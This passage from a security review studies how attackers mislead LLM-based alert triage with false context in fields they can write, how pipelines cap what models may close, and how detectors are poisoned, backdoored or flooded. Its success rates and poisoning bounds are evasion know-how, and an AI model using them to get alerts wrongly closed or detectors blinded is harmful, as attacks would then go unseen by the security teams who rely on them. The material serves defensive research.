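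False but plausible context was more effective. Canale let an automated attacker add such context and gave it only the verdict as feedback. Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 cases without added text. Of the remaining 27, it closed 22% after one attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 cases without added text and 17% of the rest after one attempt. Three more attempts did not raise that percentage.

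A real attacker would rarely see the verdicts, so the first-attempt figures are probably the better guide. Failed attempts are also conspicuous, because more than 80% of all attempts led the models to label the activity malicious. A team that looks for repeated suspicious explanations from one source might catch an attacker who keeps trying.

### Separating data from instructions

Tagging untrusted fields, the obvious defence, accounts for much of the improvement that Pandey and Bhujang measured. On classification alone, it cut the average attack success rate from 21% to 8%. The stronger defences did no better on that task, at 11% and 12%, though differences that small could be due to chance.

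Tags cannot completely separate data from instructions, because the model receives the data, the instructions and the tags themselves as one stream of text. Training only makes the model likely to respect the tags. Karanjai and colleagues describe the result as a confused deputy, a security term for a program that someone without authority can trick into using its authority for them.

Even if a model perfectly separated instructions from data, an attacker could still mislead it with false context. A false explanation of why a program is running contains no instruction for the model to ignore. The model has to decide whether to believe the explanation, and the alert may contain nothing that shows whether it is true.

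Who could have written the evidence matters more. Pandey and Bhujang recommend recording the origin of each field through to the prompt and requiring the model to cite the fields that support a benign verdict. A program outside the model could then refuse, as with scores, to close an alert when the attacker might have written all the evidence for that verdict. Pandey and Bhujang did not test this recommendation, which would also send more harmless alerts to staff.

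### Limiting what the model may close

Canale's recommended pipeline is designed for a model that will sometimes be wrong, and it restricts which alerts the model may close. Ordinary code enforces these limits, so no wording in the evidence can override them.

Rare, severe signals, such as attempts to break out of a container (the sealed environment in which a service runs), go straight to analysts. A signal qualifies if it scores at least 0.9 and comes from a rule that fires fewer than five times a day. The frequency limit keeps noisy rules from filling the queue, but an attacker who can make a rule fire more often could stop its signals from going straight to analysts.

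The remaining signals feed the risk score for each person or machine, which raises an alert at 0.7. Alerts with a risk of at least 0.9 bypass the model and go straight to analysts. The four signals of weight 0.3 in the earlier example gave a risk of 0.76, so the model could still decide how to handle that alert, but seven would give 0.92 and send it to analysts. False context does not change the score, because the system calculates it from the rules that fired. An attacker can still keep the score down by causing fewer signals or spreading them out.

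Only alerts with a risk between 0.7 and 0.9 reach the model. It can close an alert only if its verdict is benign and its confidence is at least 0.9. If the verdict is malicious or uncertain, or the confidence is lower, the alert goes to an analyst.

Canale tested the pipeline on three simulated worlds of two days each, which contained 209 attack cases. The detectors found 127. Of these, 102 (80%) reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and the other 25 depended on it. Gemini 4 lost none of the 25 and cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but each of those attacks still had another alert left.

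Canale then added the parts of the design one at a time, using recorded answers from Gemini 4:

| Design | Attacks found | False positives a day | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors alone | 60.7% | 17.8 | 0 |
| Model may close any alert | 58.7% | 3.3 | 596 |
| Closing only at confidence 0.9 or more and risk below 0.9 | 60.7% | 5.8 | 596 |
| Severe signals also bypass the model | 60.7% | 6.0 | 596 |
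| High-risk alerts skip the model call | 60.7% | 6.0 | 482 |

The limits on closing alerts kept four attacks from being dismissed, but added 2.5 false positives a day. Checking the risk before calling the model cut calls by 19% without changing any decisions, since the model could not have closed the skipped alerts anyway.

Better detection made a much larger difference. In one world, Gemini 4 left 37% of attacks in the queue when it followed simple fusion and 67% when it followed tuned graph fusion, both with 3.3 false positives a day. Graph fusion spreads risk to linked people and machines, so one attack tends to produce several alerts, and the model would have to close all of them to miss the attack. This takes up analysts' time, because the pipeline opened 4.3 separate investigations per detected attack, compared with 1.2 for tuned rules.

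The same redundancy helped against misleading text. Eight of the 25 exposed attacks included a field the attacker could write. Canale's automated attacker tried to hide seven of them, with four rounds of feedback, but all seven stayed in the queue. In two of them it got Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert, but each had another alert it could not influence. The eighth attack had only one alert, which Gemini 4 kept in the original run but closed on a second reading, without any added text. Seven attempts are too few to establish how well the design resists manipulation.

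Three new worlds gave a less favourable result. The detectors found 128 attacks, 23 of which depended on the model, and Gemini 4 lost four of those 23. Two of the four were attack types that Canale had not used when tuning the rules. Across all six worlds, Gemini 4 lost 4 of 48 exposed cases, or about 8%. At that rate, a set of 25 would show no losses about one time in nine, so the first result could easily have been luck.

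The limits help only with attacks that the detectors find. In the first three worlds, the pipeline detected 88% of attacks of the types used for tuning and 17% of other attacks.

### A model that is always 90% confident

Some organisations cannot send their logs to an outside company. Canale therefore trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to replace Gemini, using 1,208 labelled alerts from other simulated worlds. Every training answer had a confidence of 0.9, and the trained model gave 0.9 for every alert.

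The closing rule requires a confidence of at least 0.9, which every benign verdict met, so only the risk limit and the bypass for severe signals still kept attack alerts from being closed. After one pass through the training data, the model lost 15 of the 25 exposed attacks. A version trained for a second pass lost none, but only because it closed fewer alerts, and it left 10.2 false positives a day, compared with 5.8 for Gemini 4. A team can spot a constant confidence before deployment by checking whether the stated values vary.

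Canale also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model earns points for its answers. Closing a false positive earned 1 point and closing an attack cost 1, while sending an attack to review earned 0.5 and sending a false positive to review earned nothing. For an alert with probability p of being an attack, the expected points are

closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

review: 0.5p

Closing therefore earns more whenever p is below 0.4, but a security team is unlikely to want to close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack.

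On attack types absent from training, the starting model wrongly closed 36% of alerts, while the models from six reinforcement-learning runs wrongly closed between 43% and 86%. A second pass of ordinary training lowered the figure to 13%. The points may explain the difference, but Canale could not confirm this because the models' constant confidence hid their estimates of p. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times larger lowers the break-even point to about 15%, but it reduced wrongful closures in one run and slightly increased them in another.

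Canale suggests calculating confidence from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, not from its written answer, and checking the result against alerts kept out of training. This approach remains untested. Even a confidence score that varies may be unreliable under attack if the team has tested it only on unmanipulated alerts.

### Agents that search for evidence

A model can also gather evidence before it decides. In Canale's simulation, giving Gemini 4 tools to search the logs reduced lost cases from 12 to 9 but raised false positives from 3.3 to 9.3 a day. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* examines such agents in more detail using ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark that replays recorded activity from a company network under attack. Each agent starts with one alert and must search for the rest. The main test has 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack.

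Tsegai and colleagues compared five common agent designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The designs dismissed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The simplest, which searches up to three times and then answers, dismissed the fewest. Designs that kept searching, took a majority vote or reviewed their own answers used more computation and missed more attacks.

Empty searches were closely linked to missed attacks. One design, which uses each result to choose its next search, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. The agents often treated an empty result as evidence that nothing was wrong, although it may only mean that the agent looked in the wrong place.

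Asking an agent to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong. Four of the five designs retrieved fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating it.

Their own design, AIDA, requires more evidence for a dismissal. One agent searches and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. Escalation requires specific signs of malicious activity, while dismissal requires either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or a search thorough enough to justify closing the alert. A search that finds nothing counts as a gap in the evidence. AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. It made about twice as many searches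 before a dismissal as before an escalation.

The evidence rules probably did more to prevent missed attacks than the debate did. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first agent working alone missed as many attacks as the full system, using less than a fifth of the computation. The other two agents reduced false positives from five to one. In the main test, all 31 decisions that the final agent reversed were false positives.

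AIDA wrongly escalated 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. At that rate, the organisation in the running example would send its analysts about 117 false positives a day, well within its budget, and pay about $1,090 a day for the model. That estimate is rough, because three detection rules produced 96% of the harmless alerts in the test. The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using other alerts from the same recording. On a second recording, with different attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts.

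The 40.4% miss rate is not comparable with Canale's lost cases, because all 225 attack alerts came from one four-day campaign. Even the weakest agent escalated 67 of them, so an analyst would have had many chances to notice the attack. Most of the alerts came from noisy scanning of a web server. Only five came from two rarer stages, a scan for other services and an attempt to gain administrator rights, and AIDA missed four of those. The test included no added text designed to mislead the agents, so it doesn't show how AIDA would handle false context.

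## Shifting what the system learns as normal

An attacker can also change an alert's score before the alert exists. Many detectors and triage models keep learning from the activity they monitor, so an attacker can create harmless-looking events this month that lower the score of an attack next month. Researchers call this poisoning. An analyst who later checked the alert's fields might find nothing wrong, because the attacker tampered with what the model had learned as normal.

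### Why detectors keep learning

Normal activity changes as companies hire people, install software and move services. Researchers call this concept drift. A detector that stopped learning would report more and more of these changes as anomalies. Even baselines that keep learning produce more false positives when activity changes suddenly. When Canale simulated a service launch, a reorganisation and a holiday, the number rose from 317 to 393 a day.

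A rolling baseline updates its estimate of normal activity with each new event or each new day. The baselines in Canale's simulation cover 16 kinds of behaviour, such as which devices a person uses and how much data a service reads. They keep learning after the initial 12 hours, so a particular dataset counts as new only the first time a person opens it.

Other systems learn exceptions, each of which silences one rule for one person or machine. Canale's tuned rules collect them during the same 12 hours, whenever a rule fires on harmless activity. This cut false positives from 4,310 to 62 a day, while the share of attacks found fell only from 69% to 60%. Few teams could do without that reduction in false positives. In the simulator, however, harmless activity is already identified, while a real team has to assume that no attack is under way when it collects exceptions. If an intruder is already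 inside, the system may learn exceptions for the intruder's activity too. An exception is safer if it expires and if a record such as a backup schedule supports it.

The third approach is to retrain the model. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) explains that a team can train a new model on recent data, adjust the existing one in small steps, or let the model label new data itself when human labels are scarce. AACT, which closes alerts by learning from analysts' past decisions, depends on human labels. According to *METANOIA* (2025), which describes a continually learning intrusion detector, simply adding continual learning to an existing anomaly detector weakens its ability to find intrusions.

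### A baseline moved in small steps

Suppose a baseline tracks how many files an account downloads each day. The mean is 100, the spread is fixed at 10, and the system raises an alert when a value exceeds the mean by more than three spreads, so the threshold is 130. Each day, the mean moves 5% of the way towards the newest value:

new mean = old mean + 0.05 × (new value − old mean)

An intruder who controls the account downloads 130 files on the first day. That triggers no alert but raises the mean by 5% of 30, or 1.5. The threshold is now 131.5, so the intruder can download slightly more the next day.

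| Days at the threshold | Mean | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 130 |
| 7 | 110.5 | 140.5 |
| 20 | 130 | 160 |
| 47 | 170.5 | 200.5 |

After 47 days, the intruder can download 200 files in a day without an alert, although that is ten spreads above the original mean. *Should I Raise the Red Flag?* (Zohrevand and Glässer, 2019) describes this as a masking effect, in which values inside the accepted range shift a self-updating threshold until it misses an attack. A threshold that follows alert volume can shift similarly, and even a fixed one may become less accurate as normal activity changes.

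A team can detect the shift by keeping a frozen copy of the original baseline and comparing the live baseline with it. An alarm set for a difference of 10 would go off after seven days, when the threshold was only 140.5. A more careful intruder could keep the difference just below 10, but then the threshold would stay below 140 and a download of 200 files would still raise an alert.

The frozen copy eventually becomes outdated, and each time the team replaces it with the current baseline, the intruder can shift the mean by almost another 10. If the team makes a new copy every month, the intruder would need about seven months to hide a download of 200 files. Keeping a few much older copies would reveal that slower shift. Legitimate changes will also set off the alarm, so someone has to find out why the baseline moved.

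Many baselines also learn how much a measurement varies, so large swings widen the range they accept. In Canale's simulated company, nightly backups raise the copying traffic between sites to about 30 times the daytime level. A baseline that ignored the time of day found two of the 14 simulated thefts that caused spikes in this traffic, while one that compared each hour with the same hour on other days found seven. The backups were legitimate, but an intruder could hide a theft by causing similar swings.

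### How much of the traffic the attacker needs

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far an attacker can move a simple kind of baseline. Their detector turns each event into a point x. For a web request, the coordinates might record how often each three-character sequence appears. The detector stores the average of past points, called the centroid c, and raises an alert when a new point lies further than a radius r from it. After each accepted point, the centroid moves:

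c′ = c + (x − c) / n

Here n is the number of points in the detector's memory. The download baseline follows the same rule in one dimension, with r = 30 and n = 20, except that it has only an upper limit.

The attacker's progress is the displacement D, the distance the centroid has moved towards the attack, measured in radii. If the attacker supplies every new point and places each one at the edge of the accepted region, then after i points

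D = i / n

In the download example, the mean must move by 70, or 2.33 radii, which takes about 47 days (2.33 × 20). Kloft and Laskov also considered detectors that discard a random old point, or the one most similar to the new point, but the attacker's progress remained linear.

A detector that never forgets is much harder to move, because each new point counts for less than the one before:

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

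The same shift would take at least 186 days if the detector started with 20 days of history, and more than nine years if it started with a full year. But such a detector also adapts very slowly to legitimate change, and keeping up with that change was the reason for updating it.

An attacker usually supplies only part of the data, and the normal points keep pulling the centroid back. If the attacker's share is v, the expected displacement levels off:

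D ≤ v / (1 − v)

| Attacker's share of the data | Largest expected shift, in radii | Shift in the download example |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| 15% | 0.18 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 30 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 70 |
| 90% | 9 | 270 |

The expected shift stays within this limit however long the attack lasts. The intruder would have to supply more than 70% of the daily values to hide a download of 200 files.

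Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 real web requests and 20 kinds of attack. The attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region, so the attacker would have needed to control about 5.5% to 15% of the traffic. For one attack, the formula gave a minimum share of 15.2%, and in a simulation that attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

Generating 15% of the traffic to a busy public website would be expensive and conspicuous. A baseline for a single account offers much less protection, because an intruder who takes over a rarely used account may produce nearly all its activity. Pooling similar accounts into one baseline would reduce the intruder's share, but the system would then miss behaviour that is unusual for one person but normal for the group.

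The limit assumes that the detector always accepts normal points. As the centroid moves, some normal points may fall outside the accepted region. If the detector then stops learning from them, the attacker's share of the updates grows and the centroid moves faster. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose monitoring the false positive rate. When it exceeds a limit α, the system stops updating and restores an earlier, safe version. The bound becomes

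D ≤ (v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α))

With v at 5% and α at 0.5%, the largest expected shift is 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 under the simpler formula. Stopping the updates therefore keeps nearly all the protection without assuming that the detector accepts every normal point. The team can estimate the false positive rate reliably by holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, before the detector learns from it.

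This rule would not help in the download example. Raising an upper threshold makes ordinary values less likely to cause an alert, so the false positive rate would fall while the attack progressed. The comparison with a frozen copy would still work. The rule can also stop updates after a legitimate change, when the detector most needs them.

### Tests on water plant data

Gradual poisoning is harder when several measurements have to be consistent with each other. Kravchik and Shabtai (*Can't Boil This Frog*, 2020) tested such poisoning on autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress and reconstruct normal data, so that a large reconstruction error suggests an attack. They used recordings from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore, where attackers had, for example, reported a false water level to make a tank overflow.

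The simulated attacker could falsify a sensor's readings and knew the detector's settings and retraining schedule. The detector retrained only on readings that had raised no alert, so the poisoned readings also had to stay below the threshold. Poisoning worked for four of the ten attacks, and only after the researchers made the attacks smaller. Larger changes caused alerts on the poisoned readings or on normal ones.

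Simple changes to the detector stopped those four as well. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of them, probably because a false water level no longer matched the flow and the valves. The fourth had been below the alert threshold even without poisoning, and halving the threshold stopped it.

A follow-up study, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021), had less reassuring results. It recreated seven of the attacks by altering recordings of normal operation, so its results are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. When the detector examined two readings at a time, at least one of the study's two poisoning methods worked for each attack, using 1 to 11 poisoned sequences. When it examined 30 readings at a time, six of the seven attacks still worked, but they needed 5 to 39 sequences.

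The longer window only slightly reduced ordinary detection performance, from an F1 score of 0.85 to 0.83. Lowering the alert threshold also made poisoning harder and prevented some attacks. On this dataset, the threshold could be lowered from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false positives, though it probably couldn't be lowered as far on a noisier system.

Kravchik and colleagues also ran two detectors in parallel, one with a short window and one with a long window, and let either raise an alert. On an artificial signal, one attack needed 8 poisoned sequences against the short-window detector, 5 against the long-window detector, and 62 against both together. An attacker who has to avoid alerts from two models at once can make only small changes at a time.

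These tests gave the attacker more knowledge than most real intruders have, and the poisoning methods were too slow to use in real time. But adding more measurements may help less on an office network, because one employee's downloads aren't linked to another's as strictly as physical laws link a tank's water level to the flow through its pipes.

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) points out that both studies concern detectors that learn while in use. The studies do not fully cover contamination of the data a team uses to build its first model. Comparing a live baseline with the original cannot reveal an intruder whose activity was already in the original.

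### Corrupted data that stays in use

A rolling baseline recovers when the attack stops. In the download example, two weeks of normal activity would undo about half the shift. But some continually trained models keep a replay buffer, a store of old examples reused in training at every update to prevent forgetting. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) warns that a single corrupted example in this store can affect every later update. The team therefore needs to know where each stored example came from and be able to remove it.

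An attacker may also need very little bad data to corrupt a flexible model. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, poisoned detectors that classify records of network connections. Changing as little as 0.001% of the training data, or one record in 100,000, could plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model commit the error the attacker wants. On clean data, the model performed almost normally, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

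This differs from the 5.5% to 15% that Kloft and Laskov calculated because the models are of different kinds. An attacker needs many records to move an average, but a neural network can memorise a rare pattern from a few. Limiting each source's share of the training data is therefore not enough to protect a neural network. Spelter and colleagues look for the features that activate the backdoor and compare the model's behaviour with a reference model's, much as a team would compare a baseline with its frozen copy. They can then remove the suspicious data or the affected parts of the network.

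Some malware classifiers have a second model that watches for concept drift. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that attacks on classifiers work differently on these drift detectors. A team that relies on both should test them together, because a result for the classifier alone may not apply to the combination.

### Learning from analysts' decisions

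Retraining on analysts' decisions can lower the score of a genuine alert even if every decision was correct. Suppose a triage model calculates the share of each kind of alert that analysts found genuine, and closes all alerts of a kind whose share is below 5%. For one kind, 3 of the 10 past alerts were genuine, or 30%. An attacker then causes 60 harmless alerts of the same kind. Analysts rightly dismiss them, so a review of their work would find no mistakes. But the share falls to 3 in 70, or about 4%, and the model starts closing all alerts of that kind, including genuine ones.

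If all 60 came from the same machine, the team could count them as one. The share would then be 3 in 11, or 27%, and the alerts would still reach a person. An attacker could get around this by using many machines, but that requires more access and makes discovery more likely.

Wrong labels do more damage. In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes only the labels of training examples. This normally requires access to the training data, but an attacker could do something similar by misleading the person or language model that assigns the labels. If the team treats a model's verdicts as labels, one false explanation can affect the scores of many later alerts.

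Ordinary errors cause the same problem. If a team had used the smaller Gemini model's closures from Canale's simulation as labels, more than half of the attack alerts the model was given would have entered the next training set as harmless. Automatic closures should therefore stay out of the training data until a person has checked them.

A team can also test each new version on known attacks before using it. Canale describes a nightly check that runs the detectors on a newly simulated period and fails if any main measure is more than three standard deviations worse than its usual value. The check raised no false alarms in the reported trial, but Canale did not test it against poisoning. The reference values would have to stay fixed, or an attacker could gradually shift them too.

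### Rarity weighting

The baseline can be as simple as a count of how often each rule fires. Canale's rarity weighting reduces a signal's score s to w = s / (1 + f/10), where f is the rule's daily count, so other people's activity can weaken the signal. One rule flags any program that no machine in the company has run before. If it fires 300 times a day, each signal keeps only about 3% of its score. With a score of 1 each, it would take 37 such signals on one machine to reach the alert level of 0.7, even before accounting for how risk fades over time.

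Canale measured the effect by adding harmless new programs to simulated worlds that each contained 24 attacks by new malicious programs. The table shows the share of those attacks that each method found. A classifier trained on real malware and harmless software produces the static score by examining a program's file without running it.

| New harmless programs per working day | Fusion alone | Static score alone | Static score within fusion | Static score alerting directly beside fusion |
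|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| 300 | 5% | 95% | 93% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 4% | 95% | 75% | 95% |

Fusion alone went from finding 70% of the attacks to 5%, even though no attacker was trying to influence the weights. Its false positives stayed at about 38 a day, so a team that watched only the size of the queue would not have noticed the drop. An attacker could produce this effect by running many harmless new programs, or could wait for a large software rollout.

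The static score restored detection because it depends on the file's contents, not on how many other new programs appear. Fusion also discounts this score when it fires often, however, so that column falls to 75%. Letting the score raise alerts directly avoids the discount, but added about six false positives a day at the highest volume.

That solution works only while the classifier remains accurate. Canale repeated the test with harmless software built with tools absent from the classifier's training data. The static score alone produced 57 false positives a day with 300 new programs a day, and 539 with 3,000. Within fusion, the discount kept the total below 48, but the share of attacks found fell to 61% with 300 new programs and 49% with 3,000. A team that lets the classifier raise alerts directly therefore needs to limit how many it can raise.

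A gentler discount would be harder to exploit. Canale's plain fusion uses w = s / (1 + log(1 + f)), which with natural logarithms leaves about 15% of the score at 300 firings a day. In the main simulation, though, it produced nearly ten times as many false positives as the stronger discount. Counting the machines on which a rule fires, instead of every firing, would stop one compromised laptop from driving down the rule's weight by itself, but a rollout across the whole company would still lower it. For sudden increases, the system could keep the old weight until someone has explained the change, though this would produce extra false positives in the meantime.

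## Flooding the queue so that genuine alerts drop out

When staff read only the day's highest-scoring alerts, an attacker can push a genuine alert off the list without changing its score. Even minor activity, such as a burst of failed logins or a noisy scan, may trigger enough higher-scoring alerts to displace it.

### How many alerts it takes

Suppose staff read the top K alerts of the day and b alerts rank above the genuine one, which puts it in place b + 1. It drops off the list once the number of new, higher-scoring alerts reaches

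K − b

With K = 200 and b = 120, the attacker needs 80. An alert in 195th place would drop out after only six.

In the running example, 80 extra alerts would raise the day's total of 10,000 by less than 1%, too little to notice on a chart of total volume. But they would take up 40% of the 200 places on the list. If the 16 genuine alerts that staff normally read were spread evenly over the list, the flood would push out about six of them. To notice such a flood, a team has to count the alerts near the top of the ranking.

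Rarity weighting gives some protection, because it lowers the rank of alerts when a single rule floods the queue. However, it also lowers the rank of genuine alerts from that rule, and an attacker who can trigger many different rules avoids most of the reduction.

### Merging alerts

Many teams merge alerts about the same machine, account or source into one entry. K and b are then numbers of entries. If all 80 extra alerts come from one machine, they take one place, and the genuine alert moves only from 121st to 122nd. The attacker would need 80 machines or accounts to push it out. Limiting each source to five places would be a weaker defence, because 16 sources could fill the 80 places.

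K will probably be smaller after merging, since an entry with 80 alerts takes longer to read than one alert. The attacker may also trigger the flood on the machine where the real attack is happening. An analyst would then open the right entry but might miss the one alert that matters, so putting the rarest and most severe alerts at the top of each entry helps.

Merging also depends on good records. When Canale removed the list of devices from the simulation, the system could no longer connect people's devices with their accounts, and false positives from rarity-weighted fusion rose from 31 to 51 a day.

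Genuine alerts can also crowd each other out. Canale calculated what a team would find if it opened only the ten highest-scoring entries each day, where an entry holds all alerts about one person or machine within 24 hours. Tuned rarity-weighted fusion found 21% of the attacks, and graph fusion found 46%. Rarity-weighted fusion finds 63% when the limit is ten false positives a day, because genuine alerts don't count towards that limit. Attacks in the simulation are unrealistically frequent, which makes the crowding worse, but in a real company an attacker could still use a minor attack as cover for a serious one. Canale suggests merging linked entries into a single incident but did not build this.

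### Thresholds that follow the volume

Some systems raise the bar for an alert automatically when there is more data to examine. Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017) designed such a rule in *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*. Each of their detectors calculates a p-value for every event, which is the probability, under its model of normal activity, of an event at least as unlikely. An event raises an alert if its p-value is at or below a threshold β. If the model is accurate, the expected number of alerts is at most β times the number of events, so they set

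β = r / rₖ

where r is the number of alerts per minute that staff can handle and rₖ is the current number of events per minute. In their test, about 4,650 events a minute and a limit of one alert a minute gave a threshold of about 0.000215.

An event with a p-value of 0.0001 would raise an alert at that threshold. If the rate rose above 10,000 events a minute, the threshold would fall below 0.0001 and the event would go unreported. The attacker would only have to raise traffic to a little more than twice its usual level, and none of the extra events would need to look suspicious.

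Bridges and colleagues point out this weakness themselves, and their test shows a mild version of it. They added a recorded attack to five and a half hours of synthetic network traffic, and the event rate happened to nearly double during the attack. A fixed threshold chosen for the same alert rate caught 0.40% of the attack events, and the adaptive one caught 0.21%. The share of alerts that were correct fell from 86% to 32%. The attack began with an obvious scan that still produced nearly 50 alerts, so staff would probably have noticed it, but they might have missed a quieter attack.

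One proposed remedy is a separate detector that monitors the event rate. It takes one measurement per interval regardless of traffic volume, so extra traffic cannot lower its threshold. But if it learns what rate is normal, an attacker could shift its baseline by raising the rate slowly. The detector also reports only the flood, not the events it hides. A team could recover those events by storing everything that the threshold before the flood would have reported and reviewing it once the rate returns to normal.

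### When the backlog grows

With a fixed threshold, extra alerts make staff fall behind but don't push other alerts off the list. In *Two Can Play That Game*, Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2020) tested how easily an attacker could cause such a backlog. They simulated an alert-inspection centre using figures from a real one. The simulated centre receives about 1,919 alerts an hour, and its ten analysts can inspect 1,920, in order of arrival. Overtime and on-call staff can provide 28,800 extra inspections over two weeks, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning decides when to use them. An average wait of more than four hours is considered unacceptable.

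The attacker was a second learning system that could see the backlog and the number of extra inspections left. Its only possible action was to send more alerts.

| Attacker's extra alerts | Hours with an unacceptable wait |
|---|---|
| 28,800, with a daily limit | none |
| 28,800, without a daily limit | none |
| 31,680, with a daily limit | 22% |
| 28,800, with a daily limit, in groups of 30 | 12% |

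The attacker failed when its budget equalled the defender's, even when it sent all its alerts in the first few hours. With 10% more alerts, it used up the defender's extra inspections before the two weeks were over, and the backlog then stayed high. Those 31,680 alerts were only about 5% of the centre's normal traffic. The centre was vulnerable because it had almost no spare capacity from day to day.

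The attack in groups of 30 alerts exploited a staffing rule that let the centre add inspections only in blocks of 60, because an extra analyst had to work for at least 15 minutes. The policy often added too many inspections for a small group of alerts and ran out of them early. After Shah and colleagues retrained it on this attack, the policy let the backlog grow a little before adding inspections. The average wait then stayed below two hours 95% of the time and never reached the unacceptable level. Smaller groups did not defeat the retrained policy either.

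They also proved that the outcome depends heavily on the attacker's and defender's budgets if analysts work at a constant speed. A defender who can match every extra alert can limit the damage by inspecting the excess whenever the backlog passes a set level. But an attacker who can send 4,800 alerts more than the defender can match will almost certainly build a backlog of about 4,200, close to the four-hour limit, within 14 hours, whatever the defender does. The study measured only delay, so it does not show how many attacks would succeed while their alerts waited.

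A flood is most effective when staff are already busy. Kovtun, Huralnyk and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-sensitive decision-making in security operations center alert escalation under resource constraints*, modelled queues using two public network datasets. Load was at least 90% of capacity 12.4% of the time in one dataset and 14.1% in the other. When they increased arrivals by 15%, from 85% to 98% of capacity, the average backlog grew by 41% and 34% respectively. Their model handles 52 alerts a second, far more than any human team, so the pattern is more useful than the exact figures.

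### Attacks on attention

A flood can also make staff worse at judging the alerts they do open. Huang and Zhu (2021) study this in *RADAMS*, a simulation of a control room for industrial equipment. In their example, an attacker repeatedly tries wrong passwords on a database while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. They call the failed logins feints, which are attacks intended to raise alerts.

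The simulated analyst works efficiently until too many new alerts arrive during an inspection, and then slows down. The analyst may also abandon an unfinished inspection for a newer alert. RADAMS tries to prevent this by queuing up to three of the next alerts for later and making them less noticeable, for example by removing their sound. It learns how many to queue for each kind of alert from the results of earlier inspections.

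Huang and Zhu derive a formula for an analyst who always switches to the next visible alert. If alerts arrive at random at an average rate β, an inspection takes time d, and the system hides the next m alerts, the probability of having enough time to finish is

e^(−βd) × Σ (βd)ⁿ / n!, summed from n = 0 to m

| Alerts hidden | One arrival per inspection time (βd = 1) | Two arrivals (βd = 2) |
|---|---|---|
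| 0 | 37% | 14% |
| 1 | 74% | 41% |
| 2 | 92% | 68% |
| 3 | 98% | 86% |

The result depends only on the product of β and d, so an attacker can do the same damage by doubling the number of alerts or by causing alerts that take twice as long to inspect. A team that limits only the number of alerts would not be protected against the slower ones.

In the simulation, each unfinished or unread alert cost $300, while finished inspections earned a reward. RADAMS reduced the expected long-term cost by 16% to 20%, depending on the kind of alert. In the main test, the best choice was always to hide three alerts, the maximum allowed. But hiding alerts made no difference when feints cost a tenth as much as real attacks and made up more than 80% of the total. When feints cost half as much as real attacks, the attacker did the most damage by using about equal numbers of both. Making false alerts more expensive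 to cause, for example by merging them automatically, therefore limits what the attacker can achieve.

No real analysts took part, and the simulated inspections took 20 seconds or less on average, whereas security staff may need minutes or hours. If a hidden alert is genuine, the system itself delays it.

Few experiments on security analysts exist to check such a model. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which offers a platform and a set of alerts for running them, cites research showing that people perform worse when false alarms are common and real events are rare. A flood creates both conditions. According to Ndichu and colleagues, overloaded analysts cope by skimming alerts by severity, relying too much on their tools' severity ratings, and silencing whole groups of alerts. A rule written to silence a flood may stay in force long after the flood ends, so it should expire automatically.

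### Growth and overload without an attacker

A company's growth can crowd out genuine alerts even when nobody is deliberately flooding the queue. When Canale simulated ten times the people and traffic, one tuned pipeline's recall at a limit of ten false positives a day fell from 62% to 32%, because each attack had to compete with ten times as much harmless activity.

The number of alerts does not always reveal the problem. False positives from signatures rose from 4,600 to 65,000 a day, which any team would notice, but those from rarity-weighted fusion rose only from 31 to 34. Canale did not test a budget that grew with the company, so the result applies to a team whose workload grows while its staff does not.

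Detectors can also receive more events than they can process. Canale replayed the same traffic at increasing speeds and compared three policies: queueing every event, dropping new events once the wait passed a minute, and dropping only a group of low-value monitoring logs. Those logs made up 14% of events, and removing them had not measurably reduced detection.

| Replay speed | Queueing: attacks found, delay | Dropping: attacks found, events dropped | Shedding: attacks found, delay |
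|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times | 70%, 10 seconds | 70%, 0.2% | 70%, 18 seconds |
| 30,000 times | 70%, 4.7 hours | 69%, 25% | 69%, 3.8 hours |
| 100,000 times | 70%, 85 hours | 43%, 72% | 69%, 62 hours |
| 300,000 times | 70%, 315 hours | 26%, 92% | 69%, 255 hours |

(The delays are in simulated time, and 99% of detections were faster.)

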